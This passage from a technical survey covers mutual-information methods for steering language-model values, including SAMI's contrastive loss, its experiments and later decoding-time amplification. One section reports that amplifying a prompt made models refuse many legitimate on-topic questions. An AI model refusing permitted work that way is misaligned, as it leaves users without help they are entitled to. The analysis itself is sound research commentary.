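The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Suppose each token's log-probability is 0.05 nats higher under honesty than under kindness, which makes the token about 5 percent more likely. Over 200 tokens this adds up to 10 nats, which makes the whole response about 22,000 times as probable under honesty as under kindness.

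A two-way contrast asks which of two value statements produced the response. The table shows what happens to it as the response gets longer. The last column is one minus the probability given to the correct statement, which is also the size of the loss gradient with respect to the log-probability difference:

| Tokens | Total difference in nats | Probability given to honesty | Bound in nats (at most 0.693) | Size of gradient |
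|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.380 | 0.269 |
| 60 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.645 | 0.047 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.693 | 0.00005 |

At 200 tokens, the bound is practically at its maximum and the gradient is about 6,000 times smaller than at 20 tokens. Almost all of the training signal then comes from responses that are still ambiguous.

The high figure is correct, since anyone who knew both probabilities could tell almost perfectly which value was in the prompt. But the information may lie in 200 slight preferences about wording and not in the advice. Suppose one token determines whether the novelist hears the hard truth or the softened answer, with the probabilities used earlier. A softened answer counts against honesty by ln(0.7/0.2), or 1.25 nats. The other 199 tokens still favour honesty by 9.95 nats, so the contrast identifies honesty with near certainty even though the advice is what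 kindness would usually produce. The gradient is then nearly zero, so training does little to correct the advice.

Dividing each log-probability by the length of the response brings the difference back to 0.05 and the gradient to 0.49. However, it replaces the probability of the response with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and these means do not sum to 1 over all responses. The contrastive estimate is then 0.025 nats, while the information is close to 0.693. The estimate is still a valid lower bound, because the InfoNCE bound holds for any critic, but it is so loose that it is of little use for judging the amount of information. Dividing the PMI itself by length gives information per token, which a model can raise by expressing the same difference in fewer words.

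Length causes a different problem when an objective compares several responses under one value statement, as part of SAMI's objective does. If each token lowers a response's log-probability by about 1 nat, a 250-token response will have a log-probability about 50 nats lower than a 200-token one under any value statement. That difference can easily outweigh the effect of the value statement.

### Responses from the wrong distribution

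Estimates of mutual information can be far off when responses are generated at temperature zero but scored with the model's ordinary probabilities. In the novel example, the most likely response is the hard truth under honesty and the softened answer under kindness. Averaging the PMI of these two responses gives 0.59 bits, but the true mutual information is 0.19 bits for ordinary sampling and 1 bit for a model that always gives its most likely response.

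Temperature zero can also hide a dependence. If 95 percent of a model's sampled responses contained the hard truth under honesty and 55 percent did under kindness, the responses would carry 0.17 bits of information about the value. At temperature zero, every response would contain the hard truth under both values, so the information would be zero. Fränken and colleagues train SAMI on an objective defined over sampled responses but generate the responses for their win-rate comparisons at temperature zero, so a gain in one setting may not carry over to the other.

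Training often uses responses from an earlier version of the model, because generating new ones after every update is slow. Suppose training raises the probability of the hard truth from 0.8 to 0.95 under honesty and lowers it from 0.3 to 0.05 under kindness. The new model's responses carry 0.71 bits of information about the value statement. But scoring the old model's responses with the new model's probabilities gives an average log ratio of −0.14 bits, because a quarter of those responses went against their value statement, and the new model gives such responses a probability of only 0.05.

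With a fully enumerated list, this average is a Barber–Agakov lower bound on the old model's information, with the new model as the classifier. Apart from sampling error, it cannot exceed the old 0.19 bits, however much the model has changed. Fränken and colleagues draw the responses for each iteration from the previous iteration's model, so a rise in the objective within an iteration means that the model has become better at recognising which constitution produced the old responses. Testing whether it also writes differently requires fresh responses. Reweighting the old responses by the ratio of new to old probability would correct the mismatch in principle, but a shift of 0.05 nats per token over 200 tokens gives a single response a weight of about 22,000.

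A contrastive estimator must also draw its candidates from the right distribution. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* shows that the InfoNCE estimate can exceed the true mutual information when the pairs in a batch are not independent of one another.

### When the model's probabilities are hidden

Many commercial models return text without the probabilities needed to score it. Researchers then use substitutes, such as the similarity between embeddings of the response and the value statement, or a judge model's rating of how well the response follows the value. PICACO, for example, uses similarity scores.

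A similarity score or rating has no guaranteed relation to mutual information. The Barber–Agakov proof needs probabilities that sum to 1 over the value list, and it averages their logarithms. A cosine similarity of 0.8 or a rating of 4 out of 5 is not the logarithm of any probability. A model that was honest regardless of the prompt could earn top ratings for honesty, although its responses would carry no information about the value statement. The rating may be closer to what the designer wants, but it brings back the outside judge that these methods were meant to avoid.

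*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) distinguishes estimators that directly compute the density ratio from those that use a variational formula, which sometimes require less. A similarity score can serve as the critic in InfoNCE, which gives a valid but often weak lower bound on mutual information. If the correct statement beats a single alternative by 0.1 in cosine similarity, the bound is only 0.05 nats, unless one first multiplies the similarities by a suitable constant.

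Guarantees for embeddings can also rest on unrealistic assumptions. *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information* (Wang, Ding and Zou, 2025) derives a lower bound on the information in a text's embedding from how accurately a decoder can recover the tokens. The derivation assumes that every token in the vocabulary is equally common, so for real language the bound may be higher than the true value.

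Another option is to prompt a model to state the probabilities. *PromptNCE* (Woodrow and Piech, 2026) tested this on three datasets where people's answers supply the true PMI: word associations, emotions in Reddit comments, and judgements of whether one sentence follows from another. The best methods ranked pairs with correlations of 0.71, 0.58 and 0.78. On the first two datasets, the main difficulty was estimating how common each answer is overall. Giving the paper's own method the true frequencies raised its correlation on word associations from 0.70 to 0.88. But ranking the pairs by those frequencies alone would have scored 0.86, so the higher score is little evidence that the method measures the link between the two texts.

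Asking the model repeatedly and averaging its answers would mostly preserve the error. Over ten runs on word associations, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.86 with one another but only about 0.43 with the truth. Woodrow and Piech also found that offering a short list of candidate answers inflates the probabilities, because the model has to divide all the probability among them. Adding an "other" option raised the correlation for conditional probabilities on word associations from 0.21 to 0.45.

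Value steering can avoid both difficulties by predicting the value from the response rather than the reverse. The designer has a complete list of the value statements and knows how common each one is, so a judge model can assign each value a probability given the response. Even if those probabilities are inaccurate, putting them into the Barber–Agakov formula gives a valid lower bound on the mutual information, up to sampling error, as long as they sum to 1.

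### A higher estimate is not yet a better model

Even an accurate estimate may be a poor guide to what a model has learned. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen and colleagues split images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves and trained networks to maximise the estimated information between their representations of the two halves. They then measured how well a linear classifier could identify the digit from the representation of the top half.

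One experiment used invertible networks, whose input can always be reconstructed from their output. Such networks preserve all the information, so the true mutual information could not change during training. The estimate rose anyway, and so did the classifier's accuracy. Tschannen and colleagues then trained an invertible network to make the classifier's task as hard as possible. The classifier's accuracy fell below its 85 percent on raw pixels, although the mutual information was still at its maximum.

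They also compared critics. With the NWJ bound, a more flexible critic gave a higher and therefore tighter estimate, but the simplest critic produced better representations. When they trained two kinds of network to the same estimated mutual information, the convolutional network gave clearly higher accuracy. Both kinds reached about 94 percent when trained directly on the digit labels, so the gap did not come from a difference in what they could learn.

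These were small image models, and representing a digit is a different task from following a value. But the invertible networks show that an estimate and the usefulness of the result can improve together while the information stays constant. If a value-steering method raises its estimate and the model's responses also get better, the improvement could come from the choice of critic, the model's architecture or the way training limits changes to the model, rather than from added information.

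Fränken and colleagues warn that pushing SAMI's objective too far can produce "gibberish", and they limit the number of early training updates to prevent it. They report the information bound only as a sanity check and use a separate comparison to judge whether the responses follow the principles.

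## Fine-tuning a model on the information between principles and responses

SAMI, short for Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information, is the original method for steering a language model's values this way. Fränken and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. They wanted to train a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to follow written principles without using preference labels or example answers.

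### From principles to contrasting responses

SAMI needs a second model, the principle writer. A person names two principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and asks the writer to define each one and its antithesis. A constitution combines one randomly chosen version of each principle, so there are four possible constitutions. In the dialogue experiment, the antithesis of helpfulness is to give "vague and ambiguous responses", and the antithesis of harmlessness is to disregard ethics and the law. Nobody wants a model to behave this way, but the objective requires constitutions that contrast with each other.

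Training then repeats four steps:

1. Take a query from a dataset and draw two constitutions.
2. Have the model write one response under each constitution.
3. Compute the log-probability of each response under each constitution, which gives a 2-by-2 matrix.
4. Update the model so that each response becomes more probable under its own constitution, compared with the other constitution and the other response.

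Fränken and colleagues run three iterations of this loop. Each iteration starts from the original base model and trains it on responses written by the model from the previous iteration. The first iteration makes two gradient updates, the second four and the third six, with 128 examples per update. The final model is therefore the base model plus only six updates, on 768 examples in total.

### The two-sided loss

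Let π(y|c,x) be the probability that the model gives to response y under constitution c and query x. With K constitutions c₁ to c_K, and a response y_j written under each c_j, SAMI maximises the average over queries of

(1/2K) Σⱼ { ln [ π(yⱼ|cⱼ,x) / ((1/K) Σₖ π(yₖ|cⱼ,x)) ] + ln [ π(yⱼ|cⱼ,x) / ((1/K) Σₖ π(yⱼ|cₖ,x)) ] }

The first logarithm holds the constitution fixed and compares the response paired with it to the other responses. The second holds the response fixed and compares the constitution paired with it to the other constitutions. The second is the InfoNCE bound with known probabilities.

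Suppose the honesty and kindness statements from the novel example serve as the two constitutions. The model has written a hard truth under honesty and a softened answer under kindness, each a few dozen tokens long, and their log-probabilities in nats are:

| Constitution | Hard truth | Softened answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | −60.0 | −62.0 |
| Kindness | −61.5 | −61.0 |

SAMI normalises this matrix twice, once along the rows and once down the columns. In the honesty row, the hard truth leads by 2 nats, which gives it a share of 0.88. In the hard-truth column, honesty leads by only 1.5 nats, so its share is 0.82. The full result is:

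| Constitution | Hard truth, share of row | Softened answer, share of row | Hard truth, share of column | Softened answer, share of column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Kindness | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.73 |

If a model separated the two constitutions perfectly, both versions would be the identity matrix, with 1 for each matching pair and 0 elsewhere. The loss measures how far the model is from this by averaging −ln of the matching shares, which here are 0.88 and 0.62 from the rows and 0.82 and 0.73 from the columns. The loss is 0.279 nats, so the bound is ln 2 − 0.279, or 0.41 nats out of a possible 0.69.

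A gradient update raises the two matching log-probabilities and lowers the other two. It pushes hardest on the softened answer under kindness, because both of that pair's shares are low. Following CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, Fränken and colleagues combine a row loss and a column loss, and they report that this gives a more stable estimate than either loss alone.

### What the contrast over responses assumes

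The contrast over constitutions compares probabilities of the same text, so a response that is common under every constitution gains no advantage. The contrast over responses compares different texts, so it favors those that are more common overall. Dividing each probability by the response's marginal probability would correct for this and turn the score into the PMI. SAMI leaves the marginal out, which makes no difference if all responses to a query have equal marginals, as its derivation assumes.

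In the matrix above they do not. Averaged over the two constitutions, the hard truth is about 2.4 times as probable as the softened answer. After dividing by the marginals, the softened answer's share of the kindness row rises from 0.62 to 0.80, and the hard truth's share of the honesty row falls from 0.88 to 0.75. The uncorrected figures understate how well the model does at kindness, because the hard truth is more probable overall.

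When the assumption fails, the contrast is still a lower bound, but a looser one. The effect on training is a bigger problem. In this example, the row contrast raises the softened answer's probability under kindness more than it lowers that probability under honesty, so the softened answer becomes more common overall. This increase is unrelated to kindness and happens only because the softened answer was the rarer of the two.

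The loss also rewards responses for differing between constitutions when they should be the same. Suppose a user asks for a pumpkin pie recipe, and the two constitutions differ only on harmlessness. A good answer would be the same under both, but the loss falls only if the answers become distinguishable. Mentioning the constitution is an easy way to make them distinguishable, and some of SAMI's responses do so.

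### Three experiments

The first experiment used Mistral-7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, and principles written by Claude 3 Opus. The queries came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, but the experiment did not use the dataset's preference labels. Fränken and colleagues tested each model on 250 queries from the helpfulness part of the dataset and 250 from the harmlessness part, where many queries ask for something harmful.

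Fränken and colleagues gave GPT-4 the constitution with both desired principles, the query and two responses in random order, and had it choose the response more in line with the principles. Language models used as judges tend to prefer longer answers, and SAMI's answers had grown longer, so the researchers corrected for length. They computed one win rate for the queries where the trained model's response was longer than the base model's and another for the rest, then averaged the two. If a model won 75 percent of the 200 comparisons where its response was longer but only 40 percent of the other 50, its win rate would be 68 percent before the correction and 57.5 percent after it.

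After three iterations, the trained model beat its base model on 66 percent of helpful queries and 77 percent of harmless ones. It also beat Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same base model after standard instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good answers, on 54 percent of helpful queries and 57 percent of harmless ones. Fränken and colleagues conclude that SAMI aligns models better than instruction tuning, but this is a strong claim for such small margins. With 250 queries, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so 54 percent could easily be chance and 57 percent is only about two standard errors above 50.

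The task in the second experiment was to write concise, comprehensive summaries of Reddit posts. The experiment also tested whether a weak model could write the principles for a stronger one. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote principles for Mixtral-8x7B, a larger base model, and Claude 3 Opus wrote them for a second run. The experiment did not correct for length, because the constitution specified short summaries.

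The third experiment used Llama-3-70B and a more varied list of about twenty summary principles, again written by Claude 3 Opus. Some were ordinary qualities such as objectivity, while others asked for pirate jargon, emojis or Shakespearean language. Fränken and colleagues trained on some of these principles and held others out for testing. When generating training responses, the model reasoned about what the constitution required before writing each summary. The fine-tuning prompt omitted this reasoning step, so the model learned to write such summaries without reasoning first.

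| Model | Principle writer | Task | Wins against its own base model | Wins against Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Claude 3 Opus | Helpful queries | 66% | 54% |
| Mistral-7B | Claude 3 Opus | Harmless queries | 77% | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Summaries | 71% | 47% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Summaries | 63% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | Claude 3 Opus | Summaries | 70% | 44% |
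| Mixtral-8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | Summaries | 62% | 68% |
| Llama-3-70B | Claude 3 Opus | Summaries, learned principles | up to 68% | not reported |
| Llama-3-70B | Claude 3 Opus | Summaries, held-out principles | up to 67% | not reported |

Principles written by Mistral-7B-Instruct, which were one or two plain sentences, worked about as well as the much longer ones written by Claude 3 Opus, a stronger model. This is encouraging for aligning strong models with help from weaker ones, although "concise" and "comprehensive" are easy principles to write.

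Mixtral's 65 percent win rate overstates the effect of SAMI. It was measured against the instruction-tuned version of a smaller model, and Mixtral was already slightly ahead of that version before SAMI. The 63 percent win rate against its own base model better measures what the training added. Mistral-7B never overtook its own instruction-tuned version on summaries.

The held-out result matters most for steering because it suggests that the model learned to follow principles in general. Its win rate was just one point lower on new principles, and the drop should have been clearly larger if the model had only memorised the trained ones. But most of these principles concern style, and a new style is probably easier to follow than a new value, since style is visible in every sentence while a value may matter in only a few decisions.

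### How much of the gain comes from following principles

The example responses show at least one change in advice. When asked how to pick a lock, the base model lists the tools and steps, while the trained model declines and recommends a licensed locksmith. Other examples suggest that some of SAMI's wins over base models reflect basic fluency. In one, the base model repeats the same sentence about a jealous girlfriend until it reaches the length limit, while the trained model writes an ordinary summary, which a judge would prefer under almost any constitution. Base models often fail in this way.

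Human choices also helped. Fränken and colleagues shortened the dialogue principles by hand and removed training responses that began with "I'm sorry" so that the model would not learn evasive refusals. Under the harmlessness principle, the model should suggest detailed alternatives when it declines a request. The filter also discourages unhelpful refusals, so it could account for part of the 77 percent.

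All the win rates in the first two experiments come from constitutions that contain the two desired principles. They test whether responses became, for example, more helpful and harmless, but not whether the model would also become vague when told to. A model that had become helpful under every constitution could achieve high win rates even if its mutual information fell. The information bound addresses whether responses change with the constitution, but its reported values are hard to interpret.

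### Reported values above the ceiling

Fränken and colleagues report that, before any training, the base model's bound is 1.27 on helpful queries and 1.91 on harmless ones. These figures need explaining, because the ceiling is 0.69 nats with the two constitutions per query used in training, and the harmless figure is almost three times that.

The evaluation used a different set of constitutions, which partly explains this. Fränken and colleagues measured the information between responses and all four dialogue constitutions, which raises the ceiling to ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The 1.27 fits under this ceiling, but the 1.91 does not. An unusual sample of responses could not explain the excess either, because each fraction in the objective divides a probability by an average of four probabilities that includes it, so the fraction can never exceed 4, whatever the text.

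The figures would fit if they were in bits, because the ceiling for four constitutions is 2 bits. But the base model's responses to harmless queries would then already carry 96 percent of the maximum information, which leaves almost no room for improvement and is hard to reconcile with a weak initial link. The figures would also fit if the evaluation added the two contrasts without halving the sum, since the ceiling would then be 2.77 nats. Neither explanation matches the loss code printed in the paper, which uses natural logarithms and averages the two contrasts. However, that code computes the training loss, not the reported bound, and Fränken and colleagues give neither a unit nor a formula for the evaluation, so it is unclear which explanation, if either, is correct.

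The increases over the three iterations should still be meaningful if the same calculation produced every point. But it isn't safe to express the absolute levels as a share of the maximum or compare them with values from other methods.

For summaries, the starting values were only 0.10 for Mistral-7B and 0.19 for Mixtral, which is small on any of these scales. Dialogue plausibly started higher because a constitution requiring uncensored answers changes a response to a harmful request far more than a request for brevity changes a summary, especially since the prompt made every summary begin with "The post". The summaries therefore support the hypothesis of a weak initial link better than the dialogue data do.

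The appendix also gives a temperature of zero for both the training responses and the evaluation, so even a correctly computed value would not be the mutual information of the model's usual responses.

### Limits that Fränken and colleagues report

The loss depends only on differences between log-probabilities, so it does not prevent the gibberish that comes from training for too long. If all four log-probabilities in the worked matrix fell by 100 nats, both responses would become practically impossible, but the loss would still be 0.279. Only the small number of updates and the low learning rate keep the model close to its starting point. Reinforcement learning usually handles this problem with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, but Fränken and colleagues say that the penalty adds complexity and did not help in their initial tests.

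Stopping early is a crude safeguard. It limits how far the model moves but doesn't affect the direction, and anyone using a different model or dataset would have to find the right number of updates again. Because training stops early, the experiments also show little about the effects of maximising the information rather than increasing it slightly.

The second limit is that responses to both kinds of dialogue query grew longer during training, which Fränken and colleagues attribute to the way they normalise for sequence length and compare to a similar bias in DPO. The unequal marginals may also contribute, since longer responses are usually less probable and the row contrast raises the probability of the less probable response. Asking for concise summaries in the constitution reversed the trend, but that solution only suits cases where one wants short answers.

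SAMI also needs contrasts that cover the target behaviour, and at least a weak initial connection between the principles and the right behaviour. The second requirement is hard to check in advance, because the information value can be positive even when the constitution changes the response in the wrong way. For a familiar principle such as concision, reading a few responses is enough. It is less obvious how to check an unfamiliar principle, or one whose effects appear only in rare situations.

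### Tests on other tasks

*An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (Govande, 2024) is the closest thing to a replication. It is only partly independent, since it comes from the same university and Govande thanks Fränken and the lab for their support. Govande first tried to train the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on its own responses, as SAMI is meant to work, but these gave too weak a signal, so the instruction-tuned version of the same model had to write the training responses. That undercuts one of SAMI's main attractions, because instruction tuning relies on the kind of data that SAMI was supposed to replace.

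Govande used those responses to compare SAMI with DPO and with plain supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good examples. All three models had the same supervised training, after which one received DPO and another received one iteration of SAMI. Govande tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and roleplay. When GPT-4 judged which response followed the given principles better, SAMI beat DPO in 57.5 percent of comparisons and the supervised model in 58 percent. The gains over the supervised model were largest in mathematics and roleplay, and smallest in coding and science.

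When the judge saw no principles and just chose the better response, all the win rates were between 49 and 51 percent. Govande expected this, because SAMI amplifies the difference between a principle and its opposite without favouring either. The result is reasonable for a steering method, since a model can become easier to steer without becoming better overall. But it suggests that SAMI's original win rates also depended on showing GPT-4 the constitution.

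Govande also trained Mistral-7B to solve school mathematics problems, using "think step by step" and "write in LaTeX" as the principles. Neither method checked whether the solutions used for training were correct:

| Improvement in accuracy | SAMI | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per problem | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Ten attempts | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| 32 attempts | 1.2% | 5% |

Govande suspects that SAMI did worse because it gave both principles equal weight, although step-by-step reasoning matters much more for getting the right answer than LaTeX does. A simpler explanation is that supervised fine-tuning used only the responses written under the desirable principles, while SAMI trained the model to follow either those principles or the contrasting ones on request. SAMI therefore makes no use of knowing in advance which behaviour is wanted in every case.

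### Using the contrast as one part of training

In *ENIGMA*, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2025) built a SAMI-style loss into a larger training method at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, using the broadcaster's editorial policies as principles. They trained the 1-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-1B by reinforcement learning. The main reward was for the right format, with separate tags for the reasoning and the answer. A smaller reward went to responses that were easier to match to their own principle than to two others, and another term kept the model's internal states close to where they had started.

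In the experiments, comparing every principle with every other for each question, as SAMI does, made a training step about ten times slower. Seneque and colleagues instead compared each prompt with the other prompts and responses already in the batch, which took at most 1.2 times as long as training without these comparisons. They do not treat the loss as a calibrated estimate of mutual information.

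They trained with two sets of principles. In the first, the generated opposites were mostly simple negations that shared many words with the originals. In the second, they rewrote the opposites to overlap less and to describe a different procedure. The table compares the resulting models with the original and with a control that received random noise in place of the information reward. GPQA consists of difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA of questions that invite common misconceptions:

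| Model | Information bound in nats | GPQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma-3-1B | not reported | 13.6% | 38.1% |
| Control with random noise | 0.008 | 18.3% | 33.9% |
| Simple negations | 0.102 | 23.7% | 24.0% |
| Rewritten opposites | 0.094 | 20.5% | 50.2% |

The two principle sets produced nearly the same amount of information between principles and responses, about 0.1 nats out of a possible 1.1, but one raised the TruthfulQA score by 12 points and the other lowered it by 14. The amount evidently did not determine whether the model became more truthful. Seneque and colleagues conclude that what the information is about matters more than how much there is, and they say the model trained on simple negations learned "style over substance".

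These results come from one very small model, and the benchmark scores need careful interpretation. GPQA offers four options per question, so even the best score is below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Much of the improvement may come from formatting answers so that the scoring program can read them. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as correct, and the best model gave that answer when asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The control also lacked the term that stabilises the internal states, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the SAMI-style loss.

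### Where SAMI stands today

Later methods keep SAMI's idea of contrasting prompts but change other parts of the method. Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing mutual information between user-contexts and responses improves LLM personalization*, turn the contrast into preference pairs for DPO. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* replaces the constitution with numerical weights for different preferences, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. It pairs each response with the weights that response satisfies and with other weights drawn at random. This applies SAMI's contrast over constitutions to weights, and because it always scores the same response, it doesn't need the assumption of equal marginals.

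Methods based on critique and revision now compete strongly with SAMI at its original goal, training a model to follow principles it has never seen. In *Reflect* (2026), a model drafts a response, checks it against the principles and revises it. The drafts and revisions can then serve as training data without extra annotation. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train the model to do this reasoning well. They first fine-tune it on examples written largely by GPT-4.1, then use reinforcement learning in which a judge model rewards revisions that improve on the draft. Each training prompt comes with a random selection of principles from a pool of 125, so the model can't succeed by learning one fixed set.

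Bell and colleagues trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On 16 held-out principles, these models won between 82.5 and 94.7 percent of comparisons against the usual practice of putting the principles in the system prompt. They also did well on medical and financial principles from outside the training domain. These win rates are much higher than SAMI's 67 percent on held-out principles, but the models, principles and opponents all differ, so the gap is weak evidence about which training objective is better. Reflect-Reasoning normally depends on a judge, though it still works when the judge is an earlier copy of the model, while SAMI needs only the model's own probabilities.

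Bell and colleagues mention mutual information only when discussing earlier work on training without human labels, and count it among the methods that fix their principles before training. That is a little unfair to SAMI, which was tested on held-out principles. Their comparisons are with system prompts, explicit instructions to reflect, and Constitutional AI, an older method in which a model critiques its responses to produce training data. It is still unknown how SAMI would do on the same models and principles.

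## Pointwise mutual information in decoding and preference training

SAMI changes a model's weights so that value statements affect its responses more. It is also possible to leave the weights alone and change how the model picks each token. At every step, one runs the model twice, once with the value statement v in the prompt and once without it, and adds a multiple of the difference to the first result:

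score(yₜ) = log p(yₜ|y₍<t₎,v,x) + α [ log p(yₜ|y₍<t₎,v,x) − log p(yₜ|y₍<t₎,x) ]

Here y₍<t₎ is the tokens written so far. Exponentiating the scores and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the probabilities for the next token. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary prompting, and setting it to −1 removes the effect of the value statement. The term in brackets is the PMI between the value statement and the token if the model without a value statement behaves like the average over all the value statements.

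We can treat each of the two responses in the novel example as a single token. If the unprompted model gives the hard truth with probability 0.55, setting α to 1 raises the probability of the hard truth from 0.80 to 0.93 under honesty and lowers it from 0.30 to 0.13 under kindness. The mutual information rises from 0.19 to 0.53 bits without any training.

### From dull replies to adjustable prompts

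The subtraction was first used to make dialogue models' replies less generic. Models of the 2010s often answered "I don't know", since that reply fits almost any message. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2016), Li, Galley and colleagues scored each reply by its log-probability given the message, minus a multiple of its log-probability on its own. Holtzman and colleagues used a similar correction in 2021 to score the options in multiple-choice questions, so that an option would not be chosen merely because its wording was common.

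In 2023, Sanchez and colleagues adapted classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, to language models. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) describes guidance as starting from the unprompted log-probability and adding γ times the change the prompt makes to it. This is the formula above with γ = 1 + α.

In *Context Steering*, He, Pandey and colleagues (2024) applied the same formula to facts about the user, such as "I am a toddler", and called the multiplier λ. In their user study, 15 people each rated how personal 70 film descriptions were. Llama-2-7B-chat had written each description for someone who liked a particular genre. The ratings rose with λ, with a correlation of 0.67.

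He et al. deliberately chose films that didn't match the genres. At the highest setting, the description of *Blade Runner 2049* for a comedy lover mentioned "comedic relief" in Jared Leto's performance. He et al. cite this as evidence that steering changes content as well as style. But it is a strained reading of a bleak film, and it suggests that amplification can skew a description towards what the user wants to hear. On a test of science questions, accuracy fell by at most 4.6 percent at λ = 3. The method had numerical problems from about λ = 4.

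### How far amplification can shift a persona

The broadest recent test is by Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*. They contrasted a custom system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, with the default "You are a helpful assistant". Their five open models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The table gives results for two of them:

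| Test | Llama-3.1-8B at α = 0, 1, 2 | Qwen-2.5-14B at α = 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steerability towards a persona (0 to 1) | 0.76, 0.82, 0.87 | 0.69, 0.76, 0.80 |
| Formatting instructions followed | 72%, 80%, 77% | 67%, 68%, 61% |
| Error in reading level, in school grades | 1.7, 1.5, 1.4 | 3.4, 2.1, 1.8 |
| Maths accuracy when playing a weak student | 43%, 13%, 13% | 91%, 32%, 11% |
| Maths accuracy when playing a strong student | 84%, 76%, 66% | 93%, 90%, 76% |
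| On-topic questions accepted | 99%, 73%, 44% | 89%, 84%, 75% |
| Off-topic questions refused | 18%, 61%, 81% | 33%, 46%, 59% |

The first row is the closest to steering values. It measures how far one persona statement moves the model's answers to questions about personality, politics, ethics and risk. This measure improved for all five models. The effect was strong for the weak student, where Qwen-2.5-14B solved 91 percent of the problems when the prompt only told it to be bad at maths, and 11 percent at α = 2.

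Amplification also has side effects. The strong student got worse at maths, although the prompt asked for the opposite. With the default contrast, all five models that were supposed to refuse off-topic questions also accepted fewer on-topic ones, although Dong and colleagues write that acceptance of on-topic questions "remains stable or even increases". Formatting improved by 1 to 8.5 points at α = 1, but at α = 2 it was worse than without amplification in four of the five models.

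Part of the problem is the default baseline, because contrasting with it also amplifies any change that every custom prompt would cause. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar inside models. It compares a model's internal activity when it expresses a value on request with its activity when it does so without being asked. The two patterns overlapped, but the part specific to prompting made the model more compliant with instructions in general, even in translation. The study worked on activations, not token probabilities, but amplifying a prompt could plausibly strengthen this general compliance too.

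Contrasting two opposed prompts should cancel some of what they have in common. When Dong and colleagues replaced the default prompt with one describing an assistant that answers everything regardless of its role, Llama-3.1-8B refused 63 percent of off-topic questions at α = 3 and still accepted 96 percent of on-topic ones. With the default contrast, the model reached a similar refusal rate only when it also refused about a quarter of the on-topic questions. But when off-topic questions were disguised to fool the model, it refused 5 percent of them with the opposed prompt and 15 percent with the default.

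### Which words carry the information

Like its log-probability, a response's PMI is a sum with one term per token:

PMI(v;y|x) = Σₜ ln [ p(yₜ|y₍<t₎,v,x) / p(yₜ|y₍<t₎,x) ]

This is the chain rule applied to a single response, and it shows which parts of the text the score comes from. Suppose the honesty statement raises the probability of the word "honesty" in the reply to the novelist from 0.0005 to 0.02, perhaps in a phrase like "in all honesty". Suppose it also raises the probability of "not" from 0.15 to 0.30 at the point where that word changes "your book is ready" to "your book is not ready".

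The first word contributes ln(0.02/0.0005), or 3.7 nats, and the second contributes ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.7 nats. The word that names the value therefore counts more than five times as much as the word that determines what the novelist is told.

This imbalance comes from the logarithm. Since no probability can exceed 1, a word with a baseline probability of 0.15 can contribute at most 1.9 nats, even if the value statement makes it certain, while a word with a baseline of 0.0005 can contribute up to 7.6 nats. Decisions usually depend on ordinary words like "yes", "no" and "not", which are common under any value. The vocabulary of a particular value is rare elsewhere, so it can contribute much more.

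But "honesty" still appears only 2 percent of the time. Averaged over everything the model might write at each of the two points, the choice of "not" carries slightly more information, 0.072 nats against 0.054. The rare word dominates only the scores of responses that contain it. It becomes a problem when a method selects responses with a high PMI, or amplifies the PMI of each token, because the method then makes the rare word common. If the other words at each point keep their relative proportions, amplification has these effects:

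| Probability of the word | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "honesty" | 2% | 45% | 97% |
| "not" | 30% | 51% | 72% |

At α = 2 the model almost always names the value, but more than a quarter of the time it still doesn't tell the hard truth. Raising α further would fill the text with the value's vocabulary before it made the model reliably tell the hard truth.

Replacing the unprompted baseline with the true marginal limits the damage. With ten equally likely values, a response's total PMI cannot exceed 2.3 nats. If the word "honesty" has a probability of 0.02 when the prompt contains honesty and 0.0005 under each of the other nine values, it contributes 2.1 nats, most of that maximum. A reader who has seen the word can already make a good guess at which value was in the prompt, so the decision adds little. The word "not" contributes 0.60 nats if it comes before "honesty" but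 only 0.10 if it comes after. If a model opens by naming its value, the advice therefore has almost no effect on the objective.

### Why strong amplification produces bad text

A token can have a large log ratio and still make no sense. Suppose a stray token has a probability of one in 50,000 with the value statement and one in 10 million without it, a ratio of 200. At α = 2, the formula multiplies its probability by 200 squared, which gives 0.8 before rescaling. If the other tokens have ratios close to 1, the stray token has a 44 percent chance of appearing after rescaling.

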